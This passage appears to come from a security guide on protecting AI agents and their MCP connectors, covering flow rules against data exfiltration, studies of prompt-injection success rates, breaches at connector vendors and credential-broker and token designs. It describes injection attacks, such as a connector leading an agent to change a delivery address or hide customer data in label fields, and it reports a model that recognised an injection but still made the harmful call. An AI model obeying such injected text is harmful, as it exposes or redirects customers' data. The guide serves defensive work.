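A host can also block unwanted transfers without asking anyone, by recording which connection each piece of data came from and checking every call against a list of permitted transfers. The strictest version is the complete ban that Maloyan and Namiot tested. In the shop, that ban would block every label, because the address comes from Postgres.

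The shop needs a narrower rule that permits only the data a label requires:

1. The host takes the order number from the employee's message, or asks the employee to select the order.
2. Conventional code reads the name, address and parcel weight for that order from Postgres.
3. Before a label request leaves, the code compares these three fields with the database values and rejects any difference.
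4. The reference field may contain only the order number. The code rejects requests with text in any other field.

The comparison must be exact because a model can hide extra data in a permitted field, for instance after the street name. The order number has to come from the employee, since an attacker could otherwise get the model to request labels for thousands of other customers. Someone has to write and maintain such a rule for every tool that can send data out. In the tests described earlier, security rules written by models often left at least one path open, so a person should review the list.

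A rule about outgoing data does not stop the false sorting depot attack, in which the connector's text leads the agent to change an address in Postgres. The shop also needs a rule that text from the label connector cannot trigger changes to orders. This rule is hard to enforce in a shared conversation because conventional code cannot tell which text influenced the model's decision. It is safer to run the label connector in its own session, with no tool that can change orders.

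The Model Context Protocol project discusses a broader rule, under which the host treats a whole session as tainted once it has read untrusted text. The host then blocks any action that could send data out, or asks for approval, so it doesn't have to trace each piece of text through the model. But nearly all of the shop's support sessions begin with a customer's complaint, which is untrusted text, so employees would see approval prompts almost constantly. Researchers are working on finer controls, including *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents with rules on information flow, and *PACE* (2026), which takes the origin of data into account when it enforces permissions.

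A written instruction to the model cannot replace these rules. When Maloyan and Namiot told the model never to move data between servers without the user's confirmation, attack success fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. It fell further, to 31.7%, when the host itself asked the user. That is a fairer comparison than the one they make, with the 8.7% for a complete ban.

### Training models or enforcing rules outside them

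A great advantage of training is that it requires almost no effort from the user. A model that reliably ignores malicious text needs no prompts or lists of permitted transfers, and it can protect tasks that nobody anticipated. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, the attack rate ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model, while nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Choosing a model for an agent with customer data is therefore a security decision.

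The improvement may not last. Mistral Large 3 had twice the attack rate of Mistral Large 2, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked prompt injections less well than before. But Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test, so the result depends partly on the test. Results for direct attacks in a chat are also a poor guide to connectors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

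Training can also miss attacks that look like legitimate work. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method for training models to resist injected instructions, and 32.5% of the leaks still succeeded. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures in the July study, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A model also has no sure way to tell from a description whether a carrier really requires a phone number, since honest and dishonest vendors could write the same sentence.

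Enforcement outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If conventional code blocks the agent from sending order histories to the label vendor, no wording can override the block. The rules can still contain mistakes, and they restrict useful work that their authors did not foresee. *MCP-DPT* describes the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, but its survey of existing defences finds that most protect individual tools and leave gaps at the host.

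The developers of this software disagree about who should provide the protection. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. Maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain's developers considered their library, a widely used agent framework, the wrong place for validation, and Microsoft answered that its AutoGen documentation already treats MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for its own product, but a customer who combines the products may get no protection from any of them.

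The shop should use fixed rules where a mistake would expose customer data or redirect a parcel, and rely on the model's resistance to attacks for work that is hard to describe in advance, such as summarising a long complaint. It can test both with mcpvenom, the free tool that Shaikh and Montaruli released with their 45 attacks, using a planted secret instead of real customer data. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Eight of the 18 model names in the study did not specify a dated version, so a provider could replace the model behind one of those names without the shop changing anything.

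## Judging the company that runs the connector

The shop can test its own machines and agent, but not the computers where a hosted connector's operator keeps credentials. Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers got into five companies that held credentials for their users' accounts at other services. Those break-ins suggest what a customer should ask before connecting.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a sales chat application from Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for all those customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025. The theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

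The attacker counted the records in several tables, including users and support cases, and ran queries to download them. The attacker then searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and tokens for the data warehouse Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main target. Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because people paste keys and logs into them when they ask for help. The network company Cloudflare, one of the victims, advised its customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

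Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's investigators found on 28 August that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The software company Elastic had lost nothing from Salesforce, but the email tokens exposed one of its mailboxes, which contained a few emails with credentials that might still have worked.

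Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the attacker got into Salesloft. Workday, another victim, reports only that Salesloft confirmed that someone broke into its systems and stole OAuth credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the exports by revoking all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Some customers were safe even before that. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, the attackers tried the tokens for Okta's customer records, but Okta's own controls blocked them.

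### Anodot

Of the five cases, Anodot's is closest to the shop's warehouse connection. Its service looks for unusual changes in business data, so it needs standing access to its customers' databases. According to Cardiet's *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (2026), Anodot reported broad outages of its connectors for Snowflake and two Amazon services on 4 April 2026. Three days later, news reports revealed that attackers were using credentials stolen from Anodot to copy its customers' data. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026) reports that most of the thefts were from Snowflake, and that the attackers also tried to steal data from Salesforce but failed.

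The entry point is still unknown. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed responsibility for the attack and hinted that it had been inside Anodot's systems for some time. Anodot did not respond to questions, according to The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach* (2026).

Reports also differ on what the attackers stole. Most mention authentication tokens, but Ardman (2026), in *Anodot Breach Lessons*, writes that Anodot connected to Snowflake with stored passwords or RSA key pairs, in which the vendor keeps a private key. A customer can usually close the vendor's account on its own system, so Cardiet's argument that only the vendor can replace such credentials is too pessimistic. Vimeo, for example, disabled all of Anodot's credentials and removed the integration, while Snowflake locked the accounts it thought were at risk.

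The attackers claimed "dozens" of victims, while the lowest estimate is more than a dozen. Snowflake said a small number of its customers were affected. Vimeo's loss is better documented. ShinyHunters published hundreds of gigabytes of its data, mostly video titles and technical data, and Have I Been Pwned counted about 119,000 email addresses in it (*Vimeo Data Breach*). Vimeo reported that the attackers did not get videos, logins or payment card details.

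### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai offered consumers an office suite with AI agents that could act in the user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and other programs, was not a customer. But according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

The first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dated the start of the attack to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. The corrected timeline covers about two months:

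1. In about February 2026, a program called Lumma Stealer, which copies saved logins, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox.
2. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment and copied the OAuth tokens of some consumer users, including the Vercel employee.
3. The attacker used this employee's token to take over their Google Workspace account, then got into their Vercel account.
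4. From there, in March or April, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.
5. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April.

Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that no one could read its value later. This setting was off by default, so a developer who overlooked it left database passwords and API keys readable to someone inside Vercel's systems. According to Trend Micro, a project usually has 10 to 30 variables, and each could give access to a different service. Vercel (2026) initially identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a small number of others.

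Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March, told one customer and shut down the AWS environment. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment could not disable tokens the attacker had already copied. Vercel recommended that affected customers replace their exposed credentials.

There may have been an earlier warning. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had notified him on 10 April of a leaked key that existed only on Vercel. This is a single public report, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the break-in then.

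### Composio

The break-in at Composio in May 2026 began with an agent that the company used internally to monitor its infrastructure and report connector failures. According to Composio, the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one gave access to this agent. The attacker then used the agent to reach the automated systems that repair connectors.

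With that access, the attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs its customers' tools, and eventually ran arbitrary code there. Composio does not explain whether the definitions misled a model or contained code that the sandbox ran. It also does not explain how these events relate to the theft of employees' Gmail tokens, which the attacker used to sign in to auxiliary systems. By Composio's description, the Gmail tokens were not the attacker's first foothold.

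Composio listed 5,042 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were for GitHub and 12 for Gmail. Many of the others were Composio's own test accounts. The leaked connections made up about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. One of the stolen GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

The bulletin does not describe what data the attacker took from customers' accounts. It advises customers to check their GitHub activity from a period of just over eight hours on 21 May. Composio revoked the leaked connections but had to rely on users and outside services for some other credentials.

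### Klue

Klue gives sales teams information about competitors, and hundreds of large organisations connect it to their customer records, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026). On 11 June 2026 an attacker used a GitHub personal access token, a key to a GitHub account, to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that this code collected customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens.

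Sources describe the first credential differently. Klue called it a legacy credential for an integration service, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Salesforce disables Klue app* (2026). FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, calls it a service-account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). Both may refer to the same GitHub token. According to NHIMG, Klue said it had given the credential to another company in 2022 for a limited pilot, and the security company Huntress described it as long unused but still active. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, did not find out how the attacker obtained it.

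FINRA lists nine products for which the attacker stole tokens, including HubSpot, Google Drive and Slack. Datadog reports queries by the attacker only in Salesforce and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* (2026) reports that the password manager LastPass also lost customer data and warned affected customers about phishing.

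Salesforce noticed the suspicious activity and alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue then disabled the affected service and the GitHub token, and replaced its OAuth credentials. An extortion group called Icarus has since threatened several victims.

### The five breaches compared

| Vendor | Entry point | Credentials taken | Systems reached | Known losses | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's systems, first step unclear | OAuth tokens | Salesforce, a few Google mailboxes | Customer records and support cases, some with keys | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google revoked tokens |
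| Anodot, April 2026 | Unknown | Tokens, or passwords and private keys | Mainly Snowflake | Databases, including 119,000 email addresses from Vimeo | Snowflake locked accounts, Vimeo disabled credentials |
| Context.ai, February to April 2026 | Malware on an employee's computer | OAuth tokens, then Vercel customers' variables | Google Workspace, Vercel | Passwords and keys stored on Vercel | Context.ai closed its AWS environment, Vercel's customers replaced keys |
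| Composio, May 2026 | Internal monitoring agent | 5,042 connections, possibly 5,241 API keys | Mainly GitHub, some Gmail | Data losses not published | Composio revoked connections and deleted keys |
| Klue, June 2026 | Old GitHub token | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Mainly Salesforce, also Gong | Contacts, price quotes, sales messages | Klue disabled the service and replaced credentials |

### Breaches at hosting platforms in late 2026

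A connector's operator may rent servers from a hosting platform and keep its credentials there as environment variables. A break-in at the platform can then expose the connector's customers too. Several such platforms lost customers' credentials in October and November 2026.

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker combined several exploits to decrypt the variables of customers of Railway, a hosting company. The attack affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. On 30 October, Northflank told all users on its *Status Page* (2026) to assume that their variables had been decrypted, and several users confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Two days later, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) reported that variables had been stolen from some organisations on Trigger.dev, a platform for background tasks and agents.

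At Defang, whose software deploys customers' programs to the cloud, the attacker started from a GitHub application that the company used only for testing and that had more permissions than it needed. According to Defang (2026), the attacker used it to add code to one of the company's repositories and mark the code as a release. Because of this mark, Defang's build system ran the code with production credentials, which the attacker copied. Some of the credentials also gave access to the GitHub repositories and cloud accounts of customers who had installed Defang's main GitHub application. The attack took place on 12 November, and Defang confirmed it eleven days later.

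KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) cites the security company Wiz, which counted at least nine affected platforms in October alone. Northflank pointed to similar network addresses in Wiz's report, so the same attackers may be behind several of the incidents.

### Where an agent's workings mattered

Of the five main cases, only the one at Composio involved an attack through an agent. An agent that watches connectors for failures is useful partly because it can start repairs, and the attacker exploited this link between detecting a failure and starting a repair. A conventional monitoring program with the same access could have been dangerous too, but in Composio's description, the agent and the tool definitions were central to the attack.

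Context.ai's tokens were so powerful partly because the product was meant to act as an agent in many of a user's applications. The attack itself required only a stolen login and a copied token. The breaches at Drift, Anodot and Klue were ordinary vendor breaches: the attackers took credentials and called the services directly. The approval prompts and data rules the shop set up for its own agent would not have stopped any of these thefts, because the calls never passed through a customer's agent.

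Attackers may also have used AI to work faster. Composio mentions attack patterns generated by a language model, and Vercel's chief executive strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack on his company. He cited the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel's systems, but a skilled team with good scripts might also have both. Any use of AI by the attackers is irrelevant to whether connecting an agent made the victims less safe.

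### What publicised cases cannot show

These cases are not enough to calculate how likely a connector's operator is to suffer a breach, because that would require the number of comparable operators and the number of breaches among them, including those that nobody discovered or announced. Composio's 0.3% is the share of connections that leaked in a single incident, not a connection's annual risk.

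The selection also favours attacks that the attackers publicise. ShinyHunters and Icarus publicise their thefts because they want victims to pay, but a thief who quietly reads a company's data has reason to avoid attention. Misuse through an agent is especially hard to notice because it looks like normal use. None of the five cases involves a customer's agent being misled, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

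The shop also cannot treat Wiz's nine platforms as independent events and extrapolate an annual rate from them, because a single group with a method that works on many similar platforms can cause one bad month even if the risk is lower the rest of the year. The cases are a poor basis for ranking vendors too, since a company that publishes a frank incident report may be safer than a competitor that has never looked for a breach.

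### Questions for the vendor

The shop should ask the label vendor these questions in writing before it connects the hosted version. The same questions apply to the maker of its customer-relations system.

1. Which credentials will you store for us, and how long does each work? The answer should cover refresh tokens, passwords and private keys, as well as credentials for services behind the connector. The label vendor should mention the carrier account here. The shop can copy the answer into its list of connections.

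2. Which of your programs can use our tokens? An assurance that the vendor encrypts all tokens is incomplete, since the attacker at Klue added code to a service that could already use them. A better answer names a small service with no other job and explains how the vendor controls changes to its code.

3. When do you delete our tokens? The shop should ask what happens when it stops using the connector or the vendor retires a product. The vendor should also cancel the token at the service that issued it.

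4. Could a program running for another customer read our tokens? This matters most on platforms that let customers add their own tools. Ideally, each customer's tools run in a separate environment that can request only that customer's credentials. Context.ai reported no effect on its enterprise product, which runs in customers' own environments, but a small shop may not be able to buy or maintain such a product.

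5. Can your test systems reach production? Defang's testing application had enough permissions to start a release, and Composio's attacker abused employees' Gmail tokens from a staging system. Many vendors protect test systems less carefully, which is reasonable only if an attacker cannot use them to reach real credentials.

6. Which employees can read tokens or change the code that handles them? The number should be small, and a second person should approve every change before it reaches production. The shop can also ask what an attacker could do with one employee's unlocked laptop. At Context.ai, malware on an employee's computer was enough to start the whole chain.

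7. Which automated accounts and agents have similar access, and how old is the oldest credential among them? Klue already audited its secrets regularly as part of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, but the old pilot credential still worked in June. A date is therefore more informative than a statement that audits take place. For an internal agent, the shop should ask which actions need a person's approval.

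8. What permissions does the connector request by default, and does it work with fewer? The shop can check the answer by connecting a test account and reading the consent page. The label vendor has to create labels on the carrier account but probably does not need to read invoices or change the account's users. A vendor that offers only full access should have a good reason.

9. When will you tell us about an incident, and whom will you contact? The contract should require notice within a fixed number of hours once the vendor has reason to think that someone may have taken a token, even without proof of misuse. It should also cover breaches at the vendor's own suppliers. Context.ai's agents, for instance, reached users' applications through another company's service.

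10. Will you send us the evidence we need to check our own accounts? This includes the period of the attack, the affected connections and the network addresses that the attacker used. Composio published all three, although its list of affected connections gave only totals for each service. The shop should treat the first notice as a minimum, because Salesloft's estimate of who was affected proved too narrow within days.

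The shop itself should require an administrator's approval before employees connect outside applications to their work accounts, since Context.ai says Vercel's settings allowed the broad grant. It should also search its complaints, emails and notes for passwords and keys before giving a vendor access to them. Larsen and colleagues recommend such a search to victims of the Drift theft, and suggest looking for terms such as "password", "secret" and "key" or using a scanning program such as TruffleHog. If the shop removes these secrets and replaces any that still work, a thief can't use the customer-relations system to get into its other services.

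A small vendor may be careful and still be unable to answer all ten questions. But if the label vendor cannot say what it stores or who can read it, the shop is better off installing the package in the restricted container. The package still sends label requests to the vendor, but the shop decides which credentials the package receives.

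## Choosing how credentials are issued and used

When the shop connects to a service, it can often choose who holds the credential, what the credential permits, which service accepts it, how long it lasts and whether it works on a thief's computer. These choices are limited by what the service supports. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If a service offers only a key with full access, the shop can still decide where to keep the key and which requests to send with it.

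### Who holds the credential

By default, the agent or its connector holds the credential. Composio's *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* describes how applications using LangChain and CrewAI, two common agent frameworks, load the token into the agent's environment or memory at start-up. If the agent instead fetches the token from a vault for each call, hostile code in the agent can still steal it during the call. A credential broker avoids this because the token never reaches the agent.

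Suppose the shop uses a broker for its customer-relations system, and an employee asks the agent for the latest complaint about order 58213.

1. The model chooses the tool for reading complaints and supplies the order number.
2. The agent sends the request to the broker without a token. A session key shows which agent is calling and for which employee.
3. The broker looks up that employee's connection. It takes the employee's identity from the session, because hostile text could influence anything the model writes.
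4. The broker checks the request against the shop's rules, which might allow reading complaints but not deleting them.
5. The broker decrypts the access token. If the token has expired, the broker first gets a new one.
6. The broker attaches the token and sends the request to the address that the shop configured for this connection.
7. The customer-relations system checks the token and answers. The broker records the call and returns the answer to the agent.

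Composio's platform works roughly this way, according to the article *Two questions every security review asks us* (2026) by O'Leary, a Composio employee. Each call runs in a container that exists only for that call.

The session key in step 2 is also a credential. A thief who copies it can send requests through the broker until the shop ends the session, but cannot copy the token and use it directly.

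A broker also cannot hide a token from the service that receives it, so the label vendor still gets the token for its own connector even if the shop keeps it from the agent. A broker that only adds headers to web requests cannot protect the Postgres password. For that, the shop would need one that can log in to a database and pass queries through.

### How well brokers have been tested

Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic, published one of the few tests of a working broker, the company's own vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments, first with a connector for the economic-data service FRED and then with one for GitHub. They counted 16 probes in seven groups and set each probe's expected result in advance.

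Some probes searched for secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and in 12 places where programs usually store credentials. Others sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the token to a request for the wrong address. The team also tried to reach the cloud metadata service. The GitHub call had to succeed because a sandbox with no network access would otherwise have passed most of the test.

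All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work because the vault put its key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the team scored this failure separately from the 16 probes. The failure shows that somebody has to configure a broker correctly for every service.

In the experiment, code that searched the obvious places did not find the vault's secrets. The team did not test redirects, where an approved address forwards the request to another address and a poorly built broker might send the token with it. They also did not test a takeover of the approved service, or check the vault's encryption and its separation between customers. A buyer would want an outsider to test these.

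*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March had found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings, where any process on the machine could read them. In the new design, a second container called a sidecar runs next to each agent and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends each request to an address on its own machine, and the sidecar adds the right key and forwards the request. The sidecar also limits where requests can go, how large they are and how many the agent can send.

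The sidecar is best treated as an untested design. The paper's abstract describes it as part of a deployed system, but the table of the company's progress lists it only under the target of a migration, and the newest machines in use still kept their keys in a file. The paper's results from 90 days of operation are therefore evidence only about the audits and the earlier improvements.

### What the credential permits

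A broker can send any request that the token allows, so the shop should start with a token that has few permissions. In OAuth, scopes set this limit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the choice of scopes to the connector. When a client connects without a token, the connector refuses the request and can list the scopes the client needs. Under the July 2026 MCP specification, the client should then request those scopes. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope on the connector's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the vendor writes it, so the shop should read the consent page before approving.

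Permissions also tend to accumulate. Suppose the agent has a token for reading complaints and tries to edit one. The connector returns error 403 with the missing scope, and the client asks the employee to approve a new token. The client should request the old and new scopes together so that it doesn't lose existing access, but a single edit then leaves the agent with a token that can edit every complaint from then on. The shop can keep a read-only connection for daily work and a second one for edits, in line with Kenney and colleagues' advice to use separate identities for reading and writing.

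Scopes are often broad. A scope for reading complaints usually covers all complaints, although the agent needs only those about the current order. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can describe narrower permissions if the client and the authorisation server both support it.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens that carry limits such as a budget. In its example, a user gives a travel-planning agent a $5,000 limit, and that agent gives a flight-booking agent a token with a $1,500 limit. The airline would check the whole chain of delegation and refuse the booking if any agent had passed on more authority than it had. This would suit agents that hand work to other agents, but services would first have to add support for such tokens.

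### Rules for each request

The main objection to brokers is that they hide the secret but still carry out harmful requests, such as deleting a complaint because the label connector misled the agent. Surapani and colleagues argue that a valid credential does not show that the person behind the request authorised this particular action, so each tool call needs its own authorisation decision.

A broker is a good place for this decision because every request that uses a credential has to pass through it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. The agent asks the broker for permission to perform one kind of action and receives a handle that works only in the current session. For a web request, the permission fixes the method, the host, the path and the form of the content. In the shop, a handle could allow only requests to create a label, with fields for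 the name, address, parcel weight and order number. The broker refuses any other request before it uses the key.

The prototype also refuses requests that are too large, repeat an earlier message or exceed a quota, and it removes credentials from the answers. For SSH, which lets a program run commands on another computer, the broker runs the command itself, but only if the command is approved and the broker has checked the machine's identity.

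Jin and colleagues compared the CapSeal prototype with two setups in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. In tests with prompts designed to make the agent reveal an API key, both setups leaked the key in every trial and CapSeal never did. The reported margins of error correspond to about 100 trials per case. CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, so speed is not a reason to avoid using a broker.

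The results don't show whether CapSeal's rules block harmful requests. The team also tested prompts that tried to send the agent to a forbidden address or make it run a forbidden command, but these failed in every setup, including the two without a broker, so the rules had no successful attacks to prevent. The rules should still work, since a fixed program applies them, but a harder test is needed to confirm this.

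Rules that check one request at a time also fail to prevent harm that builds up over many. Each of 2,000 label requests may be valid on its own, but together they give the vendor 2,000 customers' addresses. A daily quota is a crude but effective remedy. The shop prints 200 labels a day, so a limit of 250 would rarely block normal work. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in this area, because most systems evaluate each call separately.

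The shop would also have to write and maintain the rules. O'Leary reports that on Composio, an administrator sets the organisation's maximum permissions, and each session gets a smaller set that the customer can narrow to individual tools. The customer has to build any human approval step into its own agent.

### Which service accepts it

An audience restriction prevents the label vendor from using its own connector's token to read the shop's complaints. The MCP client requests the restriction by naming the connector in the resource parameter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this works only if the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send the parameter in any case, so a token may be unrestricted even if the request named the right connector. The shop can test this by sending a token for one of its test connections to another connector,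 which should refuse it.

Connectors often need to call another service, and they need a separate token to do so. Forwarding the token the agent sent would be easiest, but the current specification bans this practice, called token passthrough.

Suppose an outside company runs a connector for the shop's customer-relations system and limits each agent to 100 complaints an hour. If the connector forwards tokens, the agent's token must also work at the customer-relations system itself, so a thief can use it there directly and bypass the limit. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives this as one reason for the ban. The guide also warns that logs can mislead, because the customer-relations system may record the connector's requests under a different identity. And if a connector accepts tokens without checking that they were issued for it, someone with a token stolen elsewhere can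 extract data through the connector.

Connectors in real use have broken this rule. *ADR-005*, a design record for an MCP server that works with the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes how the server passed its own tokens straight to Nextcloud. The developers planned two replacements. In the default option, each token would name both the connector and Nextcloud as its audience, which makes its use explicit but still lets a thief use it at both. The other option was token exchange, which uses a separate token for each.

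Token exchange is an OAuth extension from 2020. For the customer-relations connector, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the connector a token issued for the connector.
2. The connector checks the token, then sends it to the authorisation server with proof of the connector's own identity. It names the customer-relations system as the service it wants to call.
3. The authorisation server checks whether this connector may act for this employee there.
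4. The server issues a new token that only the customer-relations system accepts. It can have fewer scopes than the first, and it can name both the employee and the connector acting for them.
5. The connector calls the customer-relations system with the new token.

With token exchange, a thief who steals the agent's token can use it only at the connector, and the customer-relations system can record who really made the request. A hostile connector still gets a working token for the customer-relations system, so that token's scopes matter. Token exchange also requires an authorisation server that the customer-relations system trusts. Without one, the employee has to approve the connector's access in a separate login.

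### How long it lasts

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft, so the MCP specification recommends short-lived access tokens. How much they help depends on what else the thief steals.

The shop's customer-relations connection has an access token that lasts one hour and a refresh token that lasts 90 days. A thief who finds only the access token in a log loses access within the hour. But an unprotected label package can read the host's token file, which contains both tokens. The thief can then use the refresh token to get a new access token every hour for up to 90 days. The attacker at Klue collected both kinds of token from its customers.

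MCP requires authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own. Each refresh token works once, and the server issues a new one with the next access token. Suppose a thief copies the tokens at 6 p.m. on Friday and uses the refresh token before the agent does. When the agent tries its old copy at 9 a.m. on Monday, the server receives the same token a second time and can cancel the whole series. By then the thief has had access for 63 hours, and may keep it a little longer if the last access token hasn't expired.

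If the agent never tries to use its copy of the refresh token, the server cannot detect duplicate use, which is a good reason to close unused connections. Clients that can store a secret securely must also prove their identity when they use a refresh token, so a thief needs the client's secret as well. This requirement adds little protection if the token and the secret are stored in the same file or vault.

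The shop gains more by keeping the refresh token away from the agent. If a broker or vault holds it and gives the agent only access tokens, a thief who copies the agent's files gets only an hour of access. For a service that employees use only occasionally, the shop could also skip the refresh token and have them log in each time.

Some services check a token themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but such a service may keep accepting a token after the shop has cancelled it. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay of contacting the server acceptable in most cases. The choice makes little difference for tokens that last five minutes, but the shop should prefer a service that contacts the issuing server when a token lasts a day.

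### Whether it works on another computer

A bearer token works on any computer. The authorisation server can instead use one of two common methods to tie a token to a private key that only the client has.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address, the time and a unique number. The service checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce the signature. The label vendor cannot reuse a statement from the shop at another service, because the statement names the vendor's address.

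With mutual TLS, the client proves that it has the private key when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't have to sign a statement for every request. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate. However, many companies decrypt incoming traffic before it reaches the service, and the equipment that does this must reliably pass on the certificate details.

Both methods fail if the private key is in a file next to the token, because a thief can copy both. A security chip can prevent the key from being copied, but hostile code on the machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip. Neither method stops a misled agent from making a harmful call, since the agent signs that call like any other.

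MCP's current specification has clients send ordinary bearer tokens. Ganesan lists DPoP as an extension, so the shop would need a host, a connector and an authorisation server that all support DPoP.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, would combine such tokens with a person's signed approval. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key in their phone or computer instead of a password.

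1. A separate program, which the agent cannot control, creates a key for the customer-relations system in the office machine's security chip.
2. The head of support receives a plain description of what the agent may do and signs it with a passkey. It might allow the agent to read complaints for 30 days and require new approval for each deletion.
3. When the agent wants to read a complaint, the software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot supply a different one.
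4. The separate program checks the request against the signed description and signs it with the key.
5. The customer-relations system checks the signature and the permission, then issues a short-lived token tied to the key.
6. If the agent wants to delete a complaint, the head of support first gets a request on their phone. The approval covers only that deletion.

The design has no full implementation or measurements. Ganesan estimated that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. He points out that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, and that people may stop reading approval requests. A hostile connector could still lead the agent to misuse whatever the signed description allows.

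The design's biggest practical obstacle is that services have to accept it. For services that don't, the program could obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, as a broker does.

### The vault as a target

Attackers have reason to put much more effort into breaking into a vault that serves many companies than one that serves a single company. Kapoor's *The Composio Breach* (2026) puts the total number of API keys and GitHub tokens exposed in the Composio break-in at 10,242. Composio deleted all API keys created before late on 22 May, so even customers whose tokens were safe found that agents using those keys stopped working until someone made a new one.

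An attacker inside a vault program could read more or less of its encrypted credentials depending on where the keys are. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* compares three arrangements for a vault sold by Solo.io.

All three use envelope encryption. The vault encrypts each credential with its own data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key can stay in a different system, so a thief who copies only the vault's database cannot read the credentials.

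| Where the master key is | What an attacker in the vault program can read |
|---|---|
| On the same system as the vault | Everything, on any computer and without leaving a trace |
| In a separate key service | Everything, but only while the attacker is inside, and the key service logs each decryption |
| In a separate key service, with another program approving each decryption | Only credentials for which that program has approved a current request |

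The second arrangement leaves little time to stop an attacker. At an assumed 1,000 decryptions a second, an attacker could get the credentials for 1.7 million connections in 28 minutes. Composio had about that many connections in May. An alarm would have to cut off the vault automatically to protect most of the credentials.

In the third arrangement, the approving program checks the user's login and a recent signed message from the gateway that received the request. It then permits the vault to decrypt that user's credential for that service. The approving program has no access to the stored credentials, so an attacker needs to take over both programs to decrypt them in bulk. This adds time to each request and gives the operator another program to protect. Posta describes how the arrangement should work but reports no tests of it.

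Composio now uses envelope encryption with a separate key for each project and a master key in Amazon's key service. By O'Leary's description, this is closest to the second arrangement. The company has also stopped returning stored tokens to customers, which blocks the method Cyera used in its test. A thief with a customer's Composio key could probably still make calls through the connected accounts, because Composio offers a function that attaches the token and sends the customer's request. But the thief would no longer obtain tokens that keep working after the customer cancels the key.

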